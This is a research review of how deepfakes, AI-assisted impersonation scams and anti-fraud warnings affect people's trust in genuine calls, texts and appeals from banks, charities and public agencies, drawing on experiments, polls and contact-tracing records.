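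Distrust is less likely to spread to an innocent organisation when people have their own evidence about it. Advisers who talked to clients about their financial plans lost little, and White participants in the trust game ignored one more case of cheating by a White player. A customer of thirty years has similar evidence about her bank. Donors have no such evidence about a new charity, or one they know only from a leaflet, so it is likely to lose more after a bad story about another charity.

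Distrust that spreads to other organisations seems to fade sooner when people have to make the same decision again. Gurun and colleagues found no sign that investors had returned to their advisers four years after Madoff's arrest, but investors who had moved their money to a bank could leave it there without making another decision. Pakistani parents had to decide again with each new baby, and the effect on the newest children had begun to shrink after about a year. If this pattern holds, distrust would probably last longer in a customer who sets her phone to reject all unknown numbers than in one who hangs up on a single suspicious call, because the first customer no longer has to decide whether to trust each new caller.

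People deceived by impersonation may also blame the channel it came through, such as the telephone, rather than an organisation. If a woman blames her bank for a fake call, she may move her savings to another bank, and the industry as a whole loses little. If she blames banks in general, she has few alternatives. If she blames telephone calls, she may keep her account but insist on using the bank's app or visiting a branch. No competitor then gains, and every bank loses a quick way to warn her about theft.

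When a service has no good alternative, the harm from distrust falls mainly on the people who need the service. A taxpayer cannot use a different tax office, and the Pakistani parents who avoided formal doctors turned to healers who could not protect their children from polio.

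## Experiments on fakes, warnings and belief in genuine messages

The investors, donors and parents in the cases above had all learned of a real betrayal. People who have only watched a convincing fake, or read a warning about fakes, may also come to doubt genuine messages. Researchers have tested this mainly with political videos and news, and less often with emails, texts and letters in the names of real organisations.

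The most useful experiments measure belief in genuine items as well as fakes, so they can distinguish an improved ability to tell the two apart from a general shift toward belief or doubt.

### Seeing a deepfake

A deepfake is a video, picture or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. In an early experiment, Chadwick and Cristian Vaccari showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump with a crude word (Chadwick, 2020, *New article*). Two versions, 4 and 26 seconds long, ended with the insult. The third was 70 seconds long and revealed that an actor was supplying the voice. The researchers then asked participants whether Obama had ever called Trump that word.

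The reveal made little difference to how many people believed the insult. About 15% of those who saw the 4-second clip believed it, as did 16% of those who saw the 26-second clip and 17% of those who saw the full video with the reveal. But 35% of the 4-second group and 37% of the 26-second group said they did not know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video.

People who were uncertain also reported less trust in news on social media, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale. The short clips raised uncertainty by 8.5 percentage points, which implies a fall in trust of 0.015 points. A tiny effect in the other direction reduces the total to about 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The link between uncertainty and trust is also only a correlation, because the researchers assigned people to videos but did not control how uncertain they felt. Chadwick objected that the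 Washington Post's headline on the study "somewhat misrepresents our findings."

Every participant saw a deepfake, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing one lowers trust compared with seeing none. It also cannot show whether people became better judges or just less sure, because nobody rated a genuine video. It is much stronger evidence that fakes leave people uncertain than that they destroy trust.

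Other experiments measured harm to the person in the fake, who is in a similar position to an impersonated bank. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that deepfakes convinced more than 40% of a representative American sample that invented scandals had happened, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Written headlines and audio recordings were just as convincing. Watching the deepfakes lowered people's opinion of the politician in them about as much as other fake news or an ordinary attack advertisement did.

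In an experiment covered in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Seeing the video twice made Americans think still worse of the politician but did not make the claims more believable. Most of the damage was temporary, and feelings about the politician were recovering within a week.

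If the same holds for institutions, a customer could think less of her bank after a fake call even though she knows the bank had no part in it. The comparison has a weakness, because the videos showed politicians saying outrageous things, while a fake bank adviser sounds helpful. The customer would instead associate the bank with the attempted theft.

### Less trust but more readers

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues found that a trusted organisation can gain from the spread of fakes. They ran a field experiment with readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. In the registered plan, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), some survey respondents saw three pairs of pictures and guessed which picture in each pair was made by AI. The control group saw pairs of real pictures and answered questions unrelated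 to AI.

The guessing game raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news by 0.1, including trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. Yet the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper's site rose 2.5% straight after the survey. Five months later, 1.1% more of them were still subscribers, which Campante and colleagues equate to a fall of about a third in cancellations. Those two figures imply that only about 3% would otherwise have cancelled.

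Their explanation is that a fairly reliable source becomes more valuable when other sources become less reliable, even if readers trust it slightly less. A survey of confidence in the newspaper would have shown only the loss of trust. One member of Campante's team works for the newspaper, which has an interest in the result, though the visits and subscriptions record what readers did.

However, a newspaper's readers go to its site themselves, so a scammer who imitates the paper elsewhere does not get in their way. Bank customers do the same when they open the bank's app or walk into a branch. But when the bank calls a customer, she has to decide whether the caller is real, and the German experiment provides no evidence that she would answer more often. A charity that depends on writing to strangers has no regular visitors, so it could not gain in the way the newspaper did.

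Readers can also shift their trust from one channel to another, as a bank customer might from phone calls to branches. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two experiments in which reading news coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and printed news more. Most such coverage blames social media, so readers had a specific channel to distrust and an alternative to trust instead.

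### Warnings about fakes

Banks, police forces and consumer agencies warn the public about AI fakes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested how such a warning affects belief in real footage. The warning, printed above a video, said computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. It did not say the video was fake.

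In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version, and half of each group saw the warning. In the second, 1,925 people watched a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All the participants in this experiment knew his party, so the promise was likely to surprise them.

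Participants rated their agreement that the video was fake on a seven-point scale. The warning raised the rating of the deepfake by 0.5 points, but it also raised the rating of the real recording of the same speech by 0.73 points and that of the genuine Romney clip by 0.26. The share who agreed that the Romney clip was fake rose from 24% to 35%.

People in the first experiment could not tell the real recording from the deepfake, with or without the warning. The warning changed only their response bias in judging the videos, making them more likely to call either one fake. This increase was larger for the real video, but the difference could be chance. The warning also changed what people believed about Romney. Those who had seen it were 14 percentage points less likely to say, when asked directly, that he had ever supported access to abortion.

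The warning appeared immediately above the clip and participants answered questions straight after watching it, so the experiments measure the warning's effect at its strongest. Ternovski and colleagues recruited online volunteers and caution that other ways of informing people may work better. They cite research in which some kinds of training made people slightly better at telling real from fake, although ten rounds of practice in judging videos did not.

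Police in Pennsylvania arrested a woman and accused her of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye," but forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had altered the video.

Videos about generative AI have a similar effect on belief in written news. *Echoes of Doubt* reports an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, some of whom watched short explainers on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The explainers made people classify more online news as false, but a signal detection analysis found no improvement in telling true from false. Participants ended up leaning slightly towards calling news false.

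Some training seems to do better. In a study described in the Conway Daily Sun by one of its researchers, written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot deepfakes of politicians. But Ternovski's warning also improved scores on fakes, so this result is encouraging only if participants still believed genuine videos.

### Fact-checks, tips and their side effects

General advice about misinformation can also lower belief in true claims. In 2022 researchers ran the same experiment on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, and a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale. The researchers tested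 two versions of each intervention, one in common use and one they had redesigned to do less damage to belief in true claims.

In the United States, five of the six interventions lowered belief in the false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also lowered belief in the true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four lowered belief in the true claims, by 0.13 to 0.16 points. None had a clear effect on either kind of claim in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. The redesigned versions lowered belief in true claims about as much as the usual ones did.

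Only the fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, and only in the United States. Ordinary tips for spotting misinformation did not measurably improve this ability, but they were the only intervention that did not significantly lower belief in true claims in either the United States or Poland. In Poland, news coverage that stressed the threat of misinformation made people worse at telling true claims from false ones.

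Two other results make this less alarming. The interventions reduced belief in particular claims but had almost no effect on participants' ratings of their trust in seven institutions, including journalists, scientists and the government. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

Whether making people more suspicious helps them depends on how many of the claims they see are false and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the United States, the coverage that stressed the threat lowered belief in false claims by 0.142 points and in true ones by 0.125. If believing a false claim does as much harm as rejecting a true one, and if ratings translate evenly into decisions, the coverage helps only people who see more than about 47% false claims. Most people who read the news see far fewer. If believing a fake does twenty times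 as much harm as rejecting something genuine, as in the worked example of the bank's messages, the coverage helps once about 4% of claims are fake. The same increase in suspicion could therefore harm someone reading the news but help a bank customer.

### Scam training tested on genuine messages

Workplaces often test their staff by sending them a simulated phishing email and counting who falls for it. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment in a government ministry, some staff received an email that asked them to link their account to their mobile number. Clues that it was fake included a misspelled sender address, odd capital letters and an altered logo. This kind of test measures only how many people fall for a fake, so it cannot show how often staff mistake genuine messages for fakes.

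Other tests mix fake and genuine messages. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, participants judged 28 emails, one phishing and one legitimate for each of fourteen persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity. The pairing matters because genuine institutions also set deadlines and appeal to their own authority, so someone who treats every deadline as a sign of fraud will reject real mail.

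Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, tested how training affects people's tendency to believe fake messages and to doubt genuine ones. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, funded the research. In 2020 the agency received more than 700,000 complaints about scammers impersonating it.

Robb and Wendel assigned people at random to four groups. One group practised on six messages in the agency's name, three fake and three real. After each guess they learned the right answer and saw tips attached to the relevant parts of the message. A second group read the same tips without practising, a third read a warning that the agency already sent to the public, and a control group read about internet addiction. Between one and thirteen days later, 712 of them judged twelve new messages, seven fake and five genuine,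 in the names of the agency, Amazon, the Red Cross and others.

The next table converts their results into rates. The last column, also calculated from their averages, gives d′, the measure of discrimination.

| Group | Fakes accepted | Genuine messages rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 32% | 33% | 0.9 |
| Written tips | 31% | 35% | 0.9 |
| The agency's own warning | 34% | 34% | 0.8 |
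| Interactive practice | 26% | 25% | 1.3 |

Practice reduced both mistakes, believing fakes and doubting genuine messages, by similar amounts, so people became better at telling the messages apart without becoming more suspicious. The tips and the agency's warning had no significant effect on either mistake.

The charity messages were among the hardest to judge. In the control group, 58% accepted a fake Red Cross email that asked for urgent support and came from an address ending in "redcross.biz", while only 52% accepted a genuine Red Cross text message that asked for blood plasma. Practice cut acceptance of the fake to 37%. Acceptance of the genuine text also fell, to 46%, but that drop was small enough to be chance. The comparison uses only one fake email and one genuine text, so it doesn't measure trust in charities generally, but it does show that a real appeal can look less credible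 than a false one. None of the messages in the test were written by AI.

More than half of the control group rejected a genuine letter in which the Social Security Administration said it was contacting a few people for a quality review. But 93% accepted a genuine delivery update from Amazon. People expect parcels and are used to such emails, while few have had a letter about a quality review. Institutions that write rarely, or about unusual things, probably have more of their genuine messages rejected to begin with.

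Almost all of the improvement was on emails. The training taught people to look at the sender's full address and see where links led, and neither check works on letters or most text messages. Checking the address still helps when AI improves the writing, because the email still comes from the wrong address. There is no equivalent check for a phone call that displays the bank's real number, and Robb and Wendel did not test calls.

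The benefit of practice also faded with time. People who took the test about three and a half days after practising got 1.1 more messages right out of twelve than the control group, and those who took it after eleven or twelve days got 0.56 more. In a second experiment, 533 people judged emails in a working email program two weeks after training. Practice reduced the share of fakes they accepted from 44% to 36%, and the share of genuine messages they rejected from 29% to 25%, though the second drop could be due to chance. After four weeks the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

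In an early version of the email program, the inbox listed each sender's address instead of only a name. Participants spotted the fakes so easily that Robb and Wendel removed the addresses to make the test realistic. Showing people useful information when they need it seems to work at least as well as teaching them to look for it.

An exploratory part of the study offers indirect evidence on whether being defrauded makes people distrust genuine messages. People who had previously lost money to fraud rejected, on average, 0.13 fewer of the five genuine messages than other participants. But the margin of error runs from about 0.7 fewer to 0.4 more, so the data cannot rule out a modest increase in distrust. People who scored higher on a measure of generalized trust, or trust in strangers, rejected slightly fewer genuine messages and were no easier to fool.

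About 58% of the test messages were fake, and the participants were paid volunteers with no money at risk, so the error rates don't show how often people make these mistakes at home. The comparison between the four groups is more reliable because they all took the same test. Robb and Wendel did not ask participants afterwards how much they trusted the agency, so the study measured trust in the messages but not in the agency itself.

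### The liar's dividend

People who know that fakes are common can also use that fact to deny real wrongdoing, even if they have never made a fake and don't know how. A politician caught on tape can say that the tape is a deepfake, and this excuse becomes more plausible as convincing fakes become more common. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the probability that a genuine-looking recording is fake. In the worked example of the bank's messages, the dividend rises from 1.2% to 9.5% as the share of fakes that pass inspection goes from 10% to 90%. Even at 9.5%, the excuse that a genuine-looking message is fake would usually be false.

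In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether people reward politicians who falsely dismiss real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about real scandals involving four politicians, or in two of the experiments sometimes watched video of them. They then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation, apologized or simply denied it, or they read no response at all.

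There were two kinds of false statement. One stressed that nobody can know what is real any more, much as Spain's former foreign minister did when he answered pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. The other blamed political enemies, as an American mayor did when he called recordings of his offensive remarks phony tapes released to hurt him.

Both kinds of excuse won the politician more support than silence or an apology, and did at least as well as a plain denial. They worked on voters of different parties, a result Williamson also reports in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. They worked mainly against written stories and mostly failed when participants could watch the scandal on video, although in one experiment blaming enemies helped. In a further test, a fact-check wiped out the politician's gain.

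In these experiments, the lie increased support for the politician but did not reliably lower belief in the scandal, so some people may have supported the politician for other reasons, such as a shared dislike of the press. The lie also did not lower trust in the media, though Schiff and colleagues had expected it to.

A dishonest institution could use the same excuse. If a bank employee gave a customer ruinous advice by phone, the bank could say that the caller must have been a scammer, and the customer would probably have no recording to prove otherwise. The experiments suggest that the excuse would fail more often if she had a video, but they did not test audio. A bank also has few devoted supporters to rally to its defense, so it would have to rely on general uncertainty about what is genuine, while a charity with a passionate following might have more success.

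When a bank truthfully says that a call was fake, it says what a guilty bank would say, so customers have reason to give the denial less weight. The Chinese Red Cross's prompt denial in the Guo Meimei case did not stop the scandal. Confirmation from somebody outside the dispute, such as a regulator or a phone company that can show where the call came from, would count for more, as the fact-check did in the experiments.

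Confirming a genuine message can be just as hard. Ternovski and colleagues note that in January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although he had posted it himself. In Gabon, claims that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. If a bank sends a text to confirm that its last text was real, the customer still can't be sure, because a scammer could have sent both.

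### From political news to bank alerts and charity appeals

Political opinion influences how people judge political fakes, but it has no obvious equivalent when they judge a bank alert. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines responses to a recording, posted in March 2024, in which the Sudanese general al-Burhan appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. An investigation found that the recording was AI-generated, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Most people who rejected the recording did so because the story around it clashed with their politics, and some who believed the recording explained it away.

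A bank customer has no political reason to want a message from her bank to be true or false, so she may rely more on technical clues and warnings. A warning could therefore make her reject more genuine messages than the news experiments suggest. But she can also check her balance in the bank's app, while people reading the news have no similar way to check a politician's speech. These effects work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the news experiments which is stronger.

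The stakes were also lower in the experiments, which asked people only to rate what they saw. Believing a false headline usually does a reader no harm, but a customer who believes a fake bank call can lose her savings, and she has to decide while the caller is talking to her. The size of an effect on a seven-point belief scale is therefore a poor guide to how many real calls customers will refuse.

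The finding most likely to generalise is that telling people about fakes does not by itself make them better at recognising fakes. It held for political videos, news and Social Security emails. The effect of a single warning also seems to fade quickly. Ternovski's warning had a clear effect within minutes, but the effect on American participants in the misinformation experiment had disappeared after a week, and the Social Security warning had no visible effect days later. However, banks repeat their warnings every time a customer makes a payment, and none of these experiments tested warnings repeated that often.

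The Red Cross text message is the only direct evidence in these experiments on genuine charity appeals. *Optimizing Web Links Used in Digital Vaccination Invitations to Raise Trust* points out that text messages often lack the logos and other branding that would help people to recognise them. Its own trials asked people how they would respond to imaginary invitations, and it notes that real emails might get a different response.

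None of these experiments showed people an AI scam impersonating a real bank, charity or public body and measured whether they trusted that organisation less. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) predicts that societies may reasonably stop believing digital evidence altogether, which would make it harder for courts, banks and newspapers to establish facts. He supports this with an argument and a set of cases, not an experiment.

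*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* describes a realistic study in which researchers contacted older Americans by post, email and phone in the name of an invented agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and recorded who engaged with it. Inventing the agency avoided harm to a real one, but it also meant there was no real agency in which to measure a loss of trust.

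A direct test would need a bank or charity willing to let researchers imitate it. The researchers could send a harmless AI fake to some consenting customers and a genuine message to others, explain the fake afterwards, and track for months who answers the organisation's real calls. If the effect on trust were as small as in the German newspaper experiment (0.1 standard deviations), they would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

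## What surveys and everyday behaviour show so far

Until somebody runs such a test, the everyday evidence consists of opinion polls, which show how suspicious people say they are, and genuine callers' records of how often people don't answer. Much of the distrust in both predates generative AI, and people seem to behave less drastically than they tell pollsters.

### Suspicion in the polls

Canadian companies publish many of these polls, partly because Canada has a Fraud Prevention Month each March. For *Fact or fiction?* (2026), RBC, Canada's biggest bank, surveyed 1,540 members of an online panel in January 2026. It found that 83% agreed that people are safest treating every text, email or call as a scam until they know it is genuine. Banks give the same advice, and people can agree with it without following it. In the same poll, 76% said they had set up alerts on their bank accounts and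 credit cards. At least 59% of respondents must therefore have both agreed with the statement and said they had signed up for more messages from their bank.

Canadians were nearly as suspicious three years earlier. In RBC's *If a recession hits, Canadians worry that fraud will be worse* (2023), 77% of 1,504 adults said their first instinct was to assume that every email, call or text from a company or organisation was a scam. The survey took place in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, so AI can explain little of that 77%. The change in wording could account for the six-point rise since then, because it is easier to agree that caution is safest than to admit that your first instinct is suspicion.

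Interac (2026), a Canadian payment network, asked more directly about genuine messages in a February 2026 survey of 1,500 adults, also from an online panel. It found that 53% said they had doubted legitimate messages from trusted organisations, including phone companies and financial institutions, because scams have become so convincing. This is the closest any poll here comes to measuring trust in messages, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Interac reports no time limit, so one moment of doubt years ago would count, and the statement combines the doubt with a reason for it. In the email test by Winokur and colleagues, people rejected about 11% of genuine messages. If everyone made that mistake at random, at that rate, about half would have doubted at least one genuine message after receiving six.

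Interac's figure also groups a customer who doubted a real text and spent a minute confirming it in her bank's app with one who deleted a real fraud alert.

In a survey for the bank TD, 75% of 1,517 Canadians said they felt more vulnerable to fraud because of AI, as Cueto reports in *Three in four Canadians feel vulnerable to AI fraud*. The credit bureau Equifax Canada reports in *Canadians feel vulnerable about scams and rising fraud threats* (2026) that more than a quarter of respondents said they felt numb to suspicious messages. Banks and credit bureaus benefit when customers are careful, and they have less reason to ask how often that care leads people to reject something genuine. Questions that mention AI also can't show how much of the worry AI caused, since people seldom know how a scammer wrote an email.

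The best independent figures come from a February 2026 survey of 1,133 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, while people generally join online panels by volunteering. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 58% said they receive messages, calls or advertisements every day that they suspect are scams. The most common kinds involved package deliveries and banks, loans or credit cards. Some of the suspected scams must have been genuine messages.

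The AP-NORC poll also suggests how impersonation could damage trust in institutions. Sixty-five percent of respondents said banks and credit card companies have a lot of responsibility for blocking online scams, which gives those respondents a reason to blame their bank for a fake call.

### Calls from unknown numbers

Americans had largely stopped answering unknown numbers before voice cloning became cheap. In July 2020, 80% said they didn't generally answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020). Pew surveyed 10,211 adults recruited by random sampling of home addresses. In another American poll, in February 2026, 42% of respondents said they never answered such calls and 34% said they rarely did, a total of 76%. Collins, a radio presenter, reported that poll in *42% of People Never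 Answer Calls from Numbers They Don't Recognize* (2026) without naming the pollster.

Britain has a better comparison over time. Ofcom, the communications regulator, asked mobile users the same question in August 2022 and early 2024 (*Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages*, 2024). The next table also includes a later British poll of 6,315 people, YouGov's *Would you or would you not typically answer your phone* (2025).

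| Survey | Place and date | Answer unknown numbers | Don't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US, July 2020 | 19% generally do | 80% generally don't |
| Ofcom | UK, August 2022 | 25% usually or always | 43% rarely or never |
| Ofcom | UK, early 2024 | 28% usually or always | 42% rarely or never |
| YouGov | Britain, May 2025 | 28% typically would | 69% typically would not |
| Collins | US, February 2026 | 5% always | 76% rarely or never |

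The pollsters' questions differ too much for small differences between their results to mean anything, but there is no sign of a collapse after 2022. Answers to Ofcom's other questions moved slightly the other way. When it showed people a particular British mobile number, the share who said they were very unlikely to answer rose from 33% to 38%.

Companies that sell protection against unwanted calls report much more dramatic results. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026), from the caller identification company Truecaller, reports that 82% of Americans had ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam, up from 59% in 2024. The harm may have been slight, because people can only learn later that a call they ignored was important, and in many cases they will have learned it from a voicemail or a second call. According to ConsumerAffairs, the privacy company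 Cloaked found a lower figure, with 66% having missed an important call.

Hiya surveyed more than 12,000 people in six countries for *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* (2026). Only 14% said they immediately answer a call from a number they don't recognise, while 28% reject it and 41% wait to see whether the caller leaves a voicemail. Hiya, which sells call protection, concludes that 86% do not answer, but that figure includes 17% who chose neither rejecting the call nor waiting for a voicemail. Nearly a third of respondents said they had received an AI deepfake call in the past year, Telecompetitor reports, and 34% said scams had lowered their trust in phone calls over the same period. Listeners in experiments could barely tell AI voices from human ones, so people's own counts of deepfake calls are not very reliable.

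The volume of unwanted calls has not risen sharply either. Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls, or automated calls, in 2019, about 4.9 billion a month, according to a YouMail count reported in Deccan Herald's *Please answer your phones, US coronavirus tracers beg residents* (2020). YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.2 Billion Robocalls in March* (2026) puts the March 2026 total 12.5% below the previous March's. YouMail sells call blocking, so it would have little reason to understate the problem. In Britain, the share of mobile users who had noticed a suspicious text in the previous three months fell from 74% in 2021 to 68% in 2022 and 56% in early 2024.

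The British decline in suspicious texts may have happened because phone companies and regulators blocked more fakes, or because the fakes became harder to notice, as they do in the worked example of the bank's messages. Either way, people received fewer messages that made them suspicious, so their own experience gave them less reason to start refusing genuine ones.

Most of the damage to trust in ordinary calls from strangers, then, was done before AI arrived. AI could still do harm where people do respond, such as to texts, emails and calls that display a familiar name. Ofcom asked 1,220 people who had answered a genuine-looking call and then grown suspicious what made them suspicious. The most common answer, given by 49%, was that the voice sounded recorded, and 30% said it sounded like a bot. Better synthetic voices will remove both clues from fraudulent calls, but a bank's own automated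 alerts will still sound recorded and may still arouse suspicion.

### Contact tracers and the unanswered phone

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that unanswered calls can do harm. Health departments telephoned people who had been near an infected person and asked them to stay at home. The calls were genuine and urgent, but they had much in common with scams. In Chicago, the caller followed a script, introducing themselves as "an investigator calling from the Chicago Department of Public Health" about an important health matter, and then collected personal information.

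Kim, McWhirter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-engaged COVID-19 contact tracing initiative in Chicago*, examined records for 38,086 people whom the city's tracers tried to reach between September 2020 and December 2021. Tracers completed 47.9% of the interviews. Another 45.7% were incomplete, mostly because the tracers could not reach the person, and 6.4% of people refused.

COVID-19 contact tracers in North Carolina failed to reach 25% of the 13,401 contacts in one county and 47% of the 1,146 in another. Lash, Donovan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing in Two Counties*, suggest that people may have been reluctant to answer calls from unknown numbers, but they had no data on the reasons. Only 2% of the named contacts in the first county and 4% in the second declined daily monitoring.

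Bad records explain part of contact tracers' failure to reach people. In New Haven, Connecticut, 31% of the 1,705 people reported to the health department as infected had a missing or incorrect phone number, according to *Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Contact Tracing During a Public Health Emergency*. Tracers phoned 1,160 of the others, of whom only 17% neither answered nor called back and 11% answered but declined to take part.

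Those 17% are far fewer than the 80% of Americans who told Pew that they don't generally answer calls from unknown numbers. People who had just taken a test may have been expecting a call, so they were easier to reach than the average citizen. A simpler explanation is that people who don't answer are often only delaying the conversation. In Pew's survey, 67% of Americans said they let unknown calls ring and then check for a voicemail, and only 14% said they ignored the voicemail too.

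During an epidemic, a delay can be as bad as a refusal. In both North Carolina counties, the median time between an infected person's test and a contact being warned was six days, partly because people didn't answer their phones. To make its calls look less suspicious, Washington, DC, arranged for phones to display "DC Covid 19 Team", while Louisiana sent letters to people who didn't answer, CNN (2020) reported. Some people ignored even the calls that showed a department's name.

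Fear of scams was only one reason people ignored contact tracers' calls. Health officials interviewed by ABC News also mentioned weariness with robocalls, privacy worries and a general mistrust of the system, according to Good Morning America. Pew found that people who ignored both calls and voicemails were less comfortable with contact tracing, so some of them might have refused to cooperate even if they had been sure who was calling.

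### Clinics, researchers and fraud alerts

Staff at Weill Cornell, a medical centre in New York, often get no answer when they phone patients to arrange specialist appointments. One of its doctors told Consumer Reports, in *Why robocalls are even worse than you thought*, that patients sometimes assume an unfamiliar number is a robocall, and that the office eventually gives up. The centre does not record how much staff time this wastes or, apparently, how many patients go without a specialist.

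In a German trial, fear of impersonation made it harder for care managers to reach some patients by phone. The trial gave older people with cognitive impairment a care manager to help them during and after a hospital stay. When the pandemic ended home visits, the managers had to rely on the telephone. Some patients feared that a caller might be a scammer posing as a relative, and others were no longer used to the phone. According to *Process evaluation of the randomized trial*, the managers lost touch with several participants, who then missed parts of the care. The evaluation does not separate patients who feared scams from those who were unused to the phone.

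Telephone surveys have the longest records, and their response rates began falling decades ago. Boland, Sweeney and colleagues (2006), in *Emerging advantages and drawbacks of telephone surveying in public health research*, compared three health surveys in Ireland from the early 2000s. The share of calls that reached an eligible person fell from 52.9% to 31.8%, and the share of those people who took part fell from 58.6% to 17.7%. The cost of each completed interview rose from €4.48 to €15.65. The surveys also differed in other ways, so distrust may not explain all of these changes, and AI explains none of them. *Improving success of non-communicable diseases mobile phone surveys* attributes much of the later distrust to commercial robocalls, which also led people to install blocking software.

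This decline also affects polls. People who distrust unexpected messages are less likely to answer a pollster, and members of online panels have agreed to receive messages from strangers. Polls may therefore understate suspicion among the most suspicious people.

Blocking software also flags genuine calls. Commsrisk's *10 Takeaways from Big UK Consumer Survey of Suspicious Calls and Messages* reports Ofcom data showing that 50% had answered a mobile call marked as possible fraud or spam and found it was genuine. About half of mobile users said they would never answer such a call, so the 50% presumably covers only those who sometimes do. When a customer ignores a genuine call because of its label, the institution loses her attention before she has judged the call herself.

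None of these polls covered how often customers ignore a real fraud alert from their bank. Like a contact tracer's call, an alert is unexpected, urgent and official. But many customers have asked for alerts and can check one by looking at their account, so the tracers' figures probably overstate how many alerts are ignored. Banks could find out by comparing the alerts they send with the replies they get.

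### Institutions that gave up a channel

Some institutions have stopped using a form of contact because criminals imitate it. In January 2022, after fake texts in the name of the bank OCBC cost customers millions of dollars, Singapore's banks agreed to remove clickable links from texts and emails to retail customers. In July 2023, the US Internal Revenue Service ended most unannounced visits by officers who collect overdue taxes and began arranging appointments by letter. It cited staff safety and the difficulty taxpayers had in telling officers from scammers.

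These decisions are firmer evidence than a poll, because the institutions gave up something useful. They also show that older methods of fraud play a role. Singapore acted before ChatGPT existed, in response to fraud by ordinary text message, and a person can pose as a tax collector at someone's door without any software.

Giving up a channel can also be a sensible way to protect the others. Once a bank has promised never to send a link, a customer needs no training to recognise any text that contains one as a fake. But opening the app or typing the bank's address herself is less convenient, and she may put it off if she is busy.

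### Who bears the cost

Checking a message is easy for someone with a bank's app, but harder for someone who must wait on hold or travel to a branch. Of the 2,128 people in Ofcom's 2024 sample, 1,980 used a smartphone, so about 7% did not. Ofcom recruited them online, so the share without one must be higher among people who rarely use the internet. Of those who used a landline, 19% had a handset that did not show the caller's number.

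Older people seem to refuse more calls. Both American polls found them less likely to answer unknown numbers. In Chicago, people aged 65 or over had about twice the odds of refusing the tracer's interview, rather than completing it, as people aged 18 to 24. Their caution protects their savings, but they are also more likely to need a call from a hospital.

Poorer Americans face the opposite risk, that of answering more fake calls. Pew found that people on lower incomes were more likely to answer unknown numbers, although they were also more likely to think that impersonation happens often. One possible reason is that missing a call from an employer or a clinic would harm them more.

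Institutions also suffer when they can't reach people by phone. In New York City, about 40% of the records of infected people lacked a working phone number or required a home visit, according to *Outcomes of a Community Engagement and Information Gathering Program*. Staff who followed up in the community completed a further 62,733 interviews with infected people. A large city could hire these staff during an emergency, but a small charity that can't reach its donors by phone doesn't have that option.

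### Donors and charities

If convincing fakes were already destroying confidence in charities, donor surveys should show it. Give.org, the charity monitor, has asked American adults the same questions each December since 2017, and more than 1,500 people responded in the latest round. Its *Donor Trust Report 2026* gives the share with high trust in charities as follows:

| December | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
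|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | 19% | 19% | 17% | 18% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Differences of less than about three points between two years could be chance, so the series shows no trend, though trust may have fallen slightly. Between 2024 and 2025, high trust rose in 12 of the 13 categories of charity that Give.org lists, although the overall figure fell by a point. Most of the rises were small, and the same people rated every category, so the rises are not independent evidence.

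The share of people who said they would like charities to approach them more, or that they might give more if approached, rose from 33% in 2017 to 42% in 2025. If fear of fakes were making donors shut out appeals, that share would probably have fallen. However, people who volunteer for online surveys may welcome contact more than most.

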